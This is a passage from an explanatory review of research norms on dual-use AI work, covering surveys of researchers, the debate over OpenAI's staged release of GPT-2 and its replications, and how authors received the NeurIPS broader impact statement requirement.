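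Seven of the 23 said that some topics that might seem to be part of their field were ethically or legally off limits. Their examples included impersonation, manipulative text and military applications. The voice model might count as impersonation, even if it helps patients. Van Miltenburg replies that there can be good reasons to study every topic on the list, as long as researchers handle it carefully.

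Two respondents rejected the premise of the survey. One saw nothing about text generation that made it more open to abuse than any other technology. The other called the question "ridiculous" and asked what the negative effects of matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink might be. This objection works against requiring researchers to list every conceivable misuse. It works less well against reviewing particular releases, because a reviewer can ask how much a given tool adds to what a criminal already has, which is nothing for a hammer but might be a lot for a good voice imitator.

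### Review before the money arrives

*ESR: Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics review that researchers at Stanford University go through before they start work, much earlier than a pre-publication review. The university ties grant money to this review, which covers risks to society, including dual use. Ordinary university ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, so they would have little to say about the risk that someone later uses the results to defraud pensioners.

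Kaffee and colleagues report that the Stanford team tested the review and found that it influenced the resulting proposals. Applicants who need the money have a reason to change their plans when a panel objects, so this finding does not show that they welcomed the review.

Review at the funding stage is harder to sidestep than review before publication, because grant applicants need the panel's cooperation to get funded. Researchers also lose less by changing a plan than by shelving a year's work. The voice team, for example, could agree to add a check that the speaker consents. But the panel would have to judge the project before anyone knew that ten seconds of speech was enough. A company that pays for its own research would also never have to apply. And researchers' willingness to change a proposal doesn't show that they would let a panel stop a paper.

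### Openness in the largest survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a University College London survey with far more respondents. The researchers emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv since 2020, and the survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries, including 25% in the United States and 8% in China. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included only 4.3% of those invited, so the sample may not be representative despite its size.

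Most respondents agreed that "Advanced AI models should be open-source". The team left "open-source" undefined because its meaning is contested. Some respondents probably took it to mean downloadable weights, and others may have included code and training data. The statement also did not mention danger, and "should" can express a general preference or a rule without exceptions.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 84% of experts opposed open-sourcing powerful models without a demonstration of safety, since a researcher could want openness as the default and still expect a company to show that a particular model is safe enough. The two groups are also very different. Everyone on the London team's mailing list had put a paper on a public server, so people at secretive companies who never publish could not take part, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research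 organisations. Academics depend on open models more than companies that build their own do.

Distrust of companies may explain part of the enthusiasm for open models. A majority of respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. To someone with that worry, keeping weights on a company's servers reduces the risk of misuse but gives the company more power.

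The same researchers took misuse seriously. When the team asked what worried them most about AI, malicious use was the most common category, at 11% of answers, and existential risk made up 3%. Two thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for its uses. Researchers who divide responsibility this way could worry a great deal about fraud and still think that the police should deal with it, not the people deciding whether to publish a paper.

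According to an earlier report on the London survey responses, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning late in a technology's development rather than at the start. That preference would fit poorly with a review panel on which members of the public help decide what researchers may study.

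Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want less published, since someone might want companies to slow down but still share whatever they produce. Tech Brew also notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Respondents were therefore judging the openness of considerably weaker systems than today's.

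### Why 59% and 98% are different measurements

The years in this table are those in which people answered.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 373 NeurIPS and ICML authors | Research institutions should seriously discuss the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of harm | 59% agree |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 327 NLP authors | Building and publicly releasing an easily misused system is unethical | 59% agree |
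| Kaffee and colleagues, 2022 | 48 people working in NLP | How important dual use is to their research | 77% say somewhat or very |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | 51 experts on AGI safety and governance | AGI laboratories should review research internally for harm before publishing | 98% agree |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI preprints | Advanced AI models should be open source | Most agree |
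| van Miltenburg, 2024 | 23 researchers in text generation | Whether some research topics are out of bounds | 7 say yes |

The rise from 59% in 2019 to 98% in 2023 is not evidence that opinions changed, even though ChatGPT was released in between, because the two surveys sampled different groups. The first went to published machine learning researchers in general, and the second to people the organisers had picked for their work on AI safety and governance.

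The two proposals also applied to different people. The 2019 proposal covered universities as well as companies, so most respondents were considering a rule that would apply to them. The 2023 proposal covered only a handful of companies, and about half of the respondents didn't work at any of them. A professor can consistently want OpenAI to review its papers and object to an hour-long meeting about her own.

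The wording also made the 2019 proposal harder to accept. Zhang and colleagues described a procedure with possible consequences and reminded respondents of its drawbacks, while the experts in 2023 read a single sentence that mentioned neither. Considerably more than 59% of NeurIPS authors would probably agree with that sentence. To find out how many want research held back, a survey would have to describe a dangerous paper, specify who could stop it, and ask respondents whether they would accept the decision if the paper were theirs.

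## The staged release of GPT-2 and the argument over it

Survey respondents mostly judged research in the abstract, but in 2019 researchers argued publicly about a specific model, GPT-2, after OpenAI announced it and withheld the full version. Much of the academic reaction was hostile, though several critics objected mainly to how OpenAI had made and announced the decision. Some would have accepted a short delay or held back similar models of their own.

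### What OpenAI built and withheld

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory then moving from nonprofit to commercial status, trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. A user supplies an opening, and the model continues it by repeatedly adding a likely next word. OpenAI's best-known example began with two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report and invented an evolutionary biologist from the University of La Paz.

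GPT-2 used a familiar method and differed from earlier models mainly in size. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (numerical weights), compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model and 345 million in Google's BERT. It wrote more coherently than earlier systems, though getting a good passage often took several tries.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It published a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

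The best account of how OpenAI reached that decision is in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on interviews with AI researchers, most of whom appear under pseudonyms. "Cameron", a senior member of OpenAI, remembered colleagues saying the model should not be released before the American midterm elections of November 2018. A month or two after the elections, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed by how good it had become.

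Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron also described the decision as symbolic, a chance to do something other than the default. OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before its rival Google could. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related model, and Cameron expected Google to release such systems in the ordinary way.

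### Nine months of releases

OpenAI's August update and Shevlane's thesis give this sequence:

| Date in 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from the larger models and a basic detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | Technical report and a standard contract for sharing unreleased models |
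| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Report on the risks found and the lessons of the release |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI only began to call this a staged release in May. In February it had promised to discuss its strategy again in six months, but had not said it would release the larger models. Critics in the first weeks were therefore objecting to an indefinite restriction.

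While the larger models were still private, OpenAI shared them with a few outside groups. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

### Was the danger overstated?

Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued that OpenAI should release GPT-2. His article in the magazine, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as atom bombs and engineered viruses, and deceptive ones. Zhang argues that society can control a destructive technology only by restricting it, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase enemies from photographs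 because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did little harm because everybody had heard of it. On this view, the best protection against machine-written propaganda is to let the public see what the machine can do.

Hugh Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too weak to matter. He argued that OpenAI had picked its best samples, and that even in those the unicorns had a single horn in one sentence and four in the next. Part of this criticism was mistaken because Zhang had linked to the wrong page of samples. According to a correction to the essay, the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the selected ones.

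Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Zelikman worried most about astroturfing, or faking public support. Paying people to write fake comments is slow and expensive. Automated comments used to be recognizable because they were so similar, as when a flood of fake posts against American net neutrality rules all followed nearly the same format. Although GPT-2 tends to lose coherence over a page, it could write any number of short, varied comments on any article.

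Zelikman doubted that awareness of fake comments would help much. The other responses are unattractive. Websites could verify every user, which would end anonymity. Readers could listen only to people they already trust, or everyone could write longer posts that are harder to fake. Zelikman's objection is sound because readers can know that some comments are fake without knowing which ones, and general suspicion hurts honest writers too. But Zelikman had no measurements showing that GPT-2's comments would persuade anybody.

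The two sides also disagreed about how new the model was. One researcher, whom Shevlane quotes, wrote "So it's dangerous now" on Twitter to mock the difference between GPT-2's perplexity on a test made of Wikipedia articles, 17.48, and the previous record of 18.3. Perplexity measures how unsure a language model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words.

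Zelikman pointed to another test, LAMBADA, in which the right word depends on a longer stretch of text. The best earlier score was 99 and GPT-2 scored 8.6, where lower is better. This very large improvement matters more for fake news articles than for the two-sentence comments that Zelikman feared most.

### What is the use of a delay?

Many critics said that somebody else would soon rebuild GPT-2. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop the techniques behind such models and estimated the cost. Howard's estimate in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) started from OpenAI's previous model, which took eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 was about ten times larger, so it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting ten servers with eight processors each, at $7.34 an hour per server, would cost about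 $53,000. Howard doubled this to roughly $100,000 to allow for trial and error.

This estimate supports both sides. Howard thought copying the model would take at least a couple of months, which would give everyone some time to prepare, and did not want AI researchers to give less warning than computer security researchers do. But a government that wants to sway a foreign election could easily afford $100,000, while that is a lot for the small groups that might build defences or find out what the model can do. Howard ended up undecided.

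Zelikman also expected a copy to appear online within a few months, and conceded that the corporations and governments with the most to gain could train their own. The case for withholding was that it would give lawmakers some time to respond. This argument is weak unless lawmakers use that time, and Zelikman named no measure they were likely to pass within months.

OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term security researchers use for their own delays in publishing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attacked this comparison. With fake news there is no software maker to warn and no fix to wait for, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publication. The EFF thought the risk would only grow during a delay, because powerful institutions would build their own versions while the public remained ignorant. It was right about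 the analogy, but a delay could still have some value without a complete fix, for example if researchers used it to measure how convincing the text was, as OpenAI later did.

### Who gets to study the model?

The EFF asked OpenAI to give the full model to academics, at least. Google had published BERT in full, and other researchers had quickly built on it. Without the full GPT-2 model, outsiders could not check whether OpenAI's worries were justified or look for remedies.

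Rowan Zellers's group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI acted on the same complaint. According to Shevlane, the group had sought access to GPT-2, and OpenAI offered a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights or the ability to change how the model chose its words. The group decided that it couldn't do useful research on those terms and built its own model, Grover, between April and late May 2019.

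Grover specialised in writing fake news articles to match a headline and web address supplied by the user. Readers rated its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The group also adapted Grover into a detector for machine-written articles, which Zellers considered a good enough defence for the time being. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," Zellers told Shevlane, meaning that researchers who could not study such models would have no defence when an enemy built a better one.

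Even so, Zellers, a leading critic of OpenAI, used a loose form of staged release himself. His group published only the smaller text generators at first, because some colleagues thought the largest one was dangerous. Other researchers could get it by email after thin vetting, mostly a web search for their name.

Other researchers were sceptical that openness leads to defences. "Samwell", who worked at a large academic laboratory, told Shevlane that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons, and called the argument "motivated reasoning". A detector also protects nobody until websites pay to run it on everything people post. "Alexis", a doctoral student at Berkeley, favoured open release as the way to find out what a model can do, but acknowledged with a laugh that if it turns out to do something terrible, it is too late.

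OpenAI's partnership programme was small, which made the restriction on GPT-2 harder to sustain. Researchers who could not get the model had a reason to build their own, and OpenAI had no control over what they built.

### Hype and the missing risk assessment

The day after the announcement, Howard wrote that the reaction from academics who study language had been "largely (but not exclusively) negative". They complained that the model was nothing special, so the press should not have covered it, and that OpenAI was keeping it secret only to make it look special.

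OpenAI gave some journalists access to the full model before the announcement but gave academics none. The EFF cited a headline about bracing for the robot apocalypse. A researcher on Twitter, quoted by Shevlane, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained itself badly and to the wrong audience, the media.

Howard answered that it didn't matter whether the method was new. Every non-specialist Howard had spoken to was amazed, and in the history of technology the hard part has often been showing that something is possible. Shevlane's explanation for the hostility is that a powerful new capability earns scientific credit and also creates risk, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its model without seeming to boast. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much attention for their papers, and OpenAI was also raising money that year. It was reasonable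 to suspect OpenAI of seeking publicity, but it could have wanted publicity and still been right about the danger.

The most damaging objection was that OpenAI had explained so little of its reasoning. The EFF noted that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of possible harms but nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. It doubted that any one laboratory could judge its own work objectively, and wanted independent researchers and policy experts involved before such decisions were made. OpenAI's staff partly agreed. In April, a colleague told Cameron that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about the larger models. Cameron told Shevlane that this "successfully freaked me out".

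*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. Such a board would also have addressed one of the complaints from Zellers's group, since someone other than OpenAI would have decided whether to give them access.

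### Setting a precedent early

Some of OpenAI's defenders argued that the staged release set a useful precedent even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Cameron told Shevlane that if the field did not start changing its publication habits while the idea still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it mattered. Zelikman called GPT-2 a "toy example" with real but limited consequences, and thought it was a good case for building expectations about how to handle harder ones.

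This argument still holds after the discovery that GPT-2 is harmless, but researchers may take the next warning less seriously if the first model that a laboratory withholds turns out to be no threat. Shevlane quotes a researcher who made a similar complaint in 2020 about colleagues who invoke human-level AI after each breakthrough. The EFF feared instead that other laboratories would follow the precedent. Private laboratories already had commercial reasons to hide their data and code, and the norm of open publication was one of the few pressures on them to share. If a respected laboratory broke that norm for safety reasons, others could more easily break it for any reason.

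The two essays in The Gradient are closer on policy than their titles suggest. Hugh Zhang would accept a small delay for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman would have preferred a delay of some months to an open-ended refusal, given confidence that the law and the field would catch up in that time. Zelikman also wanted selected nonprofit institutions to have the model under contract during the delay.

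### The students who rebuilt it

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had made a copy of the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it unless someone gave him a good reason not to. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free.

Leahy talked to Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team. According to Shevlane, Clark went into more detail about disinformation than OpenAI had published. Leahy took the harm more seriously afterwards but still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping very advanced AI safe, argued that the model itself would do little damage, but that publishing it would make laboratories feel less free to take their time over a dangerous system in future. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. It turned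 out to be much weaker than the original.

On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, published a model as large as the full GPT-2 for anyone to download. Two days earlier, OpenAI had noted that nobody had yet released a model of that size. On standard tests, their model was slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model and better than the second largest.

They replicated GPT-2 because they had wanted to study it and couldn't get it, and because they thought the field needed an open version to compare later models against. They also wanted to show that staged release gave no protection, since an attacker could do what they had done. Their title said that they had replicated GPT-2 "because you can too". They had emailed some of GPT-2's creators for technical advice and got no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy team before publishing.

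The project used $500,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided for free. The students removed the figure from their post after a reader asked whether "you can too" applied to people with half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing had been wasted, because they had trained ten models and the first was the best. That works out at about $50,000 a model, very close to Howard's estimate for a single run. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000 by training for more than a month and getting it right the first time.

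Gokaslan thought Google's generosity was partly commercial. For a while, such models were much easier to train on Google's own chips than on the alternatives, and published projects advertised this. Google staff asked the two students to release their model quietly because Leahy's had attracted too much attention.

In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that let users choose the style of the text, including the style of a conspiracy theory forum. They had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, who gave them questions about possible consequences but made no recommendation. Salesforce answered the questions privately and told Shevlane that the answers were confidential. After this process, which resembled a pre-publication review, Salesforce released the model in full.

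Other groups limited what they published, as OpenAI had hoped, but not necessarily because they thought GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI knew of more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 by August. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 published only smaller models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA published the code for a model five times the size of GPT-2 but not the weights. AI21 said it was following OpenAI out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the fake news risk was exaggerated. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI. Cameron believed that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

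### What OpenAI found

OpenAI used the delay to collect evidence on three matters.

The first results on persuasion were worrying. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news stories, and in one group 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. However, a person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples, to imitate how a propaganda operation would work. The 72% figure is therefore a measure of GPT-2 with a human editor, and is weak evidence about the threat Zelikman had described, a program that posts thousands of texts no one has read.

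Detection was harder than Zellers had hoped. OpenAI reported that automatic detectors reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, and did worse when someone had trained the model further on other text. It thought a usable detector would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Suppose a website receives a million comments, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 machine-written comments but also flags 49,500 by real people, so about five out of six flagged comments are by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, that falls to about one in eleven.

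OpenAI found little actual misuse of GPT-2. Shevlane describes OpenAI's final report, in November, as cautiously optimistic because the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared on public platforms. This is decent evidence against a large and clumsy campaign but weaker evidence against a careful one, since nobody could reliably recognise the text and OpenAI could not see how people used the model after downloading it.

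These findings only partly explain why OpenAI released the full model. Cameron admitted that the number of similar models already in circulation also contributed to the decision.

### How researchers saw their own role

Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021, most lasting about an hour, and collected thousands of tweets. The thesis also covers other episodes, so not every interview was about GPT-2. Shevlane met some interviewees at conferences and found others by emailing paper authors. Most of the people emailed never answered, and a few declined because they did not think about such topics and preferred to get on with their research. Shevlane thinks those who agreed were probably more interested in risk than their colleagues, and that several saw the interviewer as a kind of journalist and became defensive about how the field publishes. Readers can use the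 interviews to learn how people reason, but not to estimate how many reason that way.

Some interviewees thought of a trained model as a form of knowledge, which they considered good. When Shevlane asked the most senior researcher at a large company laboratory what they would do with a model they believed would do more harm than good, the researcher couldn't think of such a case. Shevlane objects that a model is also a working tool, and that researchers themselves often have no idea what is going on inside it.

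More often, critics of staged release said that preventing misuse was somebody else's job. "Frankie", an American researcher, called misuse a policy problem that the research community could not possibly address. "Noel", a professor who also worked at a technology company, said that a person can stab someone in the eye with a pen, and that society decides whether a technology does harm. O'Donovan and colleagues saw the same "division of moral labour" in their much larger survey.

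"Elliot", a doctoral student in Canada, expected everything they worked on to be "pretty harmful" but carried on, reasoning that somebody else would do it otherwise. Another doctoral student, "Charlie", thought the idea that people simply decide how to use their tools barely made sense, because economic incentives push everyone so strongly.

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI brought researchers and managers together over dinner to discuss whether pre-publication review at company laboratories should include a check for malicious uses. The guests did not agree, but one who had recently designed a major laboratory's review process left keen to look into adding the check.

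### What a public row can show about a field

The loudest reactions to GPT-2 came within days, mostly on Twitter and blogs, from people with strong feelings about it. The argument therefore largely left out the researchers who told Shevlane that they never thought about these matters, as well as people who privately approved but did not want to defend a company that their colleagues were mocking. Howard's impression that academics were mostly negative was probably accurate for the people Howard was reading, but nobody measured the views of other academics.

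The hostile reaction is consistent with the finding that most of the NeurIPS and ICML authors surveyed that autumn favored pre-publication review. The EFF wanted more discussion before such decisions, and an author could support review in general while thinking OpenAI had reviewed GPT-2 badly. The argument is better evidence of what researchers would demand from a restriction than of whether they support review. They wanted a stated end date, access for people who could study the model, and reasons outsiders could check, none of which OpenAI offered in February.

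### Whose predictions held up

The critics were right that others could rebuild GPT-2. An assistant professor at New York University had told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. A full-sized public copy took just over six months to appear, and by then more than five groups had rebuilt the model privately. Groups were slower to publish copies than to make them. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates the delay at four to seven months.

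As far as anyone could tell by November 2019, they were also right that GPT-2 would not flood the internet with propaganda. This does not confirm Hugh Zhang's theory that publicity makes deceptive technology less dangerous. GPT-2 may have done little harm because people had learned to be suspicious, because it was too awkward to use, or because propagandists had cheaper methods.

The EFF had warned that other laboratories would start to see withholding models as acceptable. In early 2020, Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters and kept the weights private, and Google did the same with a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot. That June, OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2, only through a paid service. In 2026, the leading companies ordinarily keep their strongest models private. GPT-2 may have made this easier to defend in public, but companies with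 models to sell would probably have stopped giving them away anyway.

The defenders had better support for a narrower point, that a laboratory can learn something from staging a release. OpenAI used a staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that this revealed uses nobody had been focusing on, such as steering programs that generate pictures. Staged release has not become a settled custom, though. Looking back in 2023, Solaiman found that some people still recommended it but that there was no standard length for the stages.

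In 2020, Cameron predicted that within two years it would look very odd that everyone had released everything as open source. Four years later, most of the AI researchers in the London survey still said that advanced models should be open source.

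## The NeurIPS broader impact requirement and how authors received it

In February 2020, NeurIPS announced that everyone submitting a paper that year would have to write about the good and the harm their work might do. Most researchers could ignore the argument over GPT-2, which concerned one company's model, but this rule applied to everyone who submitted. Authors submitted more than 9,400 papers that year. Some valued the exercise, others mocked it, and a few prominent people considered it political. The rule was almost entirely about disclosing harm. A separate ethics review could block a paper, but it has blocked very few.

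### Where the idea came from

*It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first published as a blog post in March 2018, is the best-known argument for such a rule. Its twelve authors complained that computing researchers wrote only about the benefits of their work, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that every paper and grant proposal consider "all reasonable broader impacts", with supporting references. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage, which for a paper on the invented voice model would certainly have included fraud.

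Hecht and colleagues proposed that reviewers penalize authors for leaving out harms, and expected reviewers to reject many papers on those grounds. But they did not want reviewers to reject a paper for being harmful, even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good after allowing for future research and new laws. Instead, employers would count a record of such projects against a researcher when hiring or promoting, as they do with plagiarism. Hecht and colleagues were stricter about grant proposals, arguing that taxpayers have no duty to fund research that hurts them.

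They also anticipated the objection that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They replied that papers and grant proposals already predict benefits, which are just as uncertain. This shows that the usual practice is inconsistent, though authors could also fix that by dropping the claims about benefits. The better reply was that some harms are easy to foresee. It was obvious for years that driverless cars could put drivers out of work.

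If authors and reviewers disagreed about whether an effect was bad, Hecht and colleagues would require the authors only to list it. They accepted that some papers, possibly including their own, would suffer unfairly while standards developed. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would be better than saying nothing.

Because peer review does not apply to preprints, they also asked technology journalists to question researchers about harm in the same way, and some of them wanted the press to stop covering preprints altogether.

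### What the 2020 call demanded

*The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* (Ofer, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the two new passages in the call. In the first, NeurIPS required a statement of the work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and told authors to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. In the second, it warned that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for example if the work creates or reinforces unfair bias or has "a primary purpose of harm or injury".

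The organisers soon softened the first demand. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers told authors no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, although reviewers would check whether it was adequate. Authors could write that the question did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact and financial conflicts* that the statements would be published with the papers.

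The voice team could have met the first demand by writing a paragraph about fraud, and still put the weights online. The second would probably not have stopped them either, because the model's main purpose is to help patients, and most dual-use research has a similarly respectable main purpose. NeurIPS could still have rejected such a paper, since the examples in the call were not a complete list, but authors had little reason to expect it.

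### Reflection, expertise and politics

The organisers argued that the field now affected society enough that researchers had to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products. Several of the researchers Shevlane interviewed about GPT-2 had instead thought that dealing with misuse was a job for society or policymakers.

Some early supporters expected little from the statements. Replying to Ofer's post, David Kristoffersson called the rule promising but pointed out that machine learning researchers have no training in analysing effects on society, and that without guidance they would think of "wildly different things". Gordon Seidoh Worley thought the rule would at best make concern for safety seem normal, and at worst add a section of fluff to some papers. Another commenter cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once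 people aim at it. A fourth called the rule "wokeness gone wild". LessWrong's readers worry about AI more than most people do, so this small sample probably leans towards the rule.

The possibility of rejection drew a more public attack. In December 2020 GeekWire reported that Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, had tweeted in alarm that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews. He asked how anyone would guard against ideological bias, and since when conferences were "in the business of policing the perceived ethics of technical papers". Rumman Chowdhury, who had led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, replied that people like Domingos lacked the humility to admit they had no skill in qualitative work.

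The exchange became part of a bitter quarrel that was also about "cancel culture" and the researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. The university's computer science department publicly denounced Domingos's comments, according to GeekWire. Chowdhury had a point about expertise, but it doesn't answer the question about bias, since experts can be biased too. Evidence that ethics reviewers with different views reach the same verdict would be a better answer, but nobody had such evidence in 2020.

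Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who had helped study the 2020 statements, wrote *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* in early 2024. Hullman thought authors had little incentive to be candid, could not tell how reviewers used the statements, and mostly lacked the training to write them well. Hullman proposed that authors cite existing critical research in the related work section. Every researcher knows how to find and cite earlier papers.

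One reader replied that this would make things worse. Authors rushing to meet a deadline would copy the same few citations from one another, good or bad, and critics would rush out papers to become the standard citation. The same reader suggested properly testing the requirement by exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers and checking a year later whether their effects seemed any less ethical. Effects on society would be very hard to measure that way, but the test could show whether writing a statement changes what authors release. Hullman answered that the post did not endorse the statements and that they would probably remain.

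### A survey of fifty researchers

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous online survey about the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault, who both worked at Element AI, a company in Montreal, advertised it on Slack channels, email lists and social media. Fifty people answered, of whom 72% were academics and about a third were graduate students. Only 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

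The great majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8% (which works out to 31 of the 37) wrote it with their co-authors, without outside help. Almost half did not find it challenging. Others found it hard because their theoretical work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement "one more burden" on overworked researchers, and one admitted they had not been particularly rigorous.

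More than three quarters of respondents who had submitted papers believed the statements played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. Authors who believe the statement won't affect the decision have little reason to spend much time on it. Yet some respondents valued the requirement, including one who wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

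The respondents split 56% to 44% against "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement. Those who objected may still have supported the rule, since someone could find the framing too broad but want authors to discuss misuse. Abuhamad and Rheault did not report how many respondents wanted to keep the rule. They describe a general feeling that assessing impact matters, and uncertainty about who should do it and how. Respondents most wanted examples of good statements, which 92% said would have helped.

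The survey is too small to settle much. A split of 28 people to 22 has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so the true figure could easily lie on the other side of half. The finding that people wrote their statements without help is better supported. Even with a random sample of 37, though, the true share would probably lie anywhere between 69% and 92%, and this sample was not random. Nobody knows how many people saw the link, and those who answered may have been unusually keen on the rule or unusually annoyed by it. The respondents who submitted papers also represent at most one submission in 250. The survey is useful as a record of the reasons people gave and as a sign that quick, unaided statements were common.

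The broader impact statement, an hour or two of work by the authors themselves, was close to the pre-publication review that 59% of researchers had endorsed in 2019, except that such a review could lead to withholding some of the work. NeurIPS asked authors what harm their work could do, but not whether they had considered withholding any of it. Researchers who resented the statement may have been willing to withhold a dangerous model, and may have thought that writing a paragraph about the danger was a poor substitute.

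### What statements could achieve, and how they could backfire

Prunkl and colleagues, most of whom worked at Oxford, were sympathetic to the rule but doubted that it would work without a lot more effort. Several had written a guide to help authors comply, and two had also worked on the 2019 survey.

In the best case, researchers would spot uses and technical failures that outsiders would miss. Lawmakers and other scientists would then have more time to respond, and some authors might change what they work on. The statements would also show where researchers agree about a risk, which would help policymakers.

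But authors could write vague or misleading statements. Readers who see a short list of minor risks may conclude that the authors considered the major ones and ruled them out. Company researchers are especially likely to mention only minor risks, because admitting to worse ones could hurt their employers legally or commercially. Asking untrained people to predict social consequences in a few paragraphs could also make them think such predictions are easy. Or they might come to resent the subject, and the field could split along political lines. By the time Prunkl and colleagues published, in January 2021, the quarrel around Domingos had shown that the fear of a political split was reasonable.

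Their most telling evidence comes from an earlier British experiment, in which a research funder asked nanoscience grant applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks their projects might create. Very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about small matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they had not known how to go about it and felt "out of their depth". Those who got further had brought in specialists from other fields, which few of the authors Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed did.

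Another weakness was that authors wrote their NeurIPS statements after they had finished the research. Prunkl and colleagues suggested clearer instructions, prizes for good statements and help from outside experts. They also wanted reviewers to assess the statements, and listed rejecting papers with unsatisfactory ones as one option. The threat of rejection would give authors a strong reason to try harder, but it would also make candour riskier if reviewers marked down papers with alarming statements.

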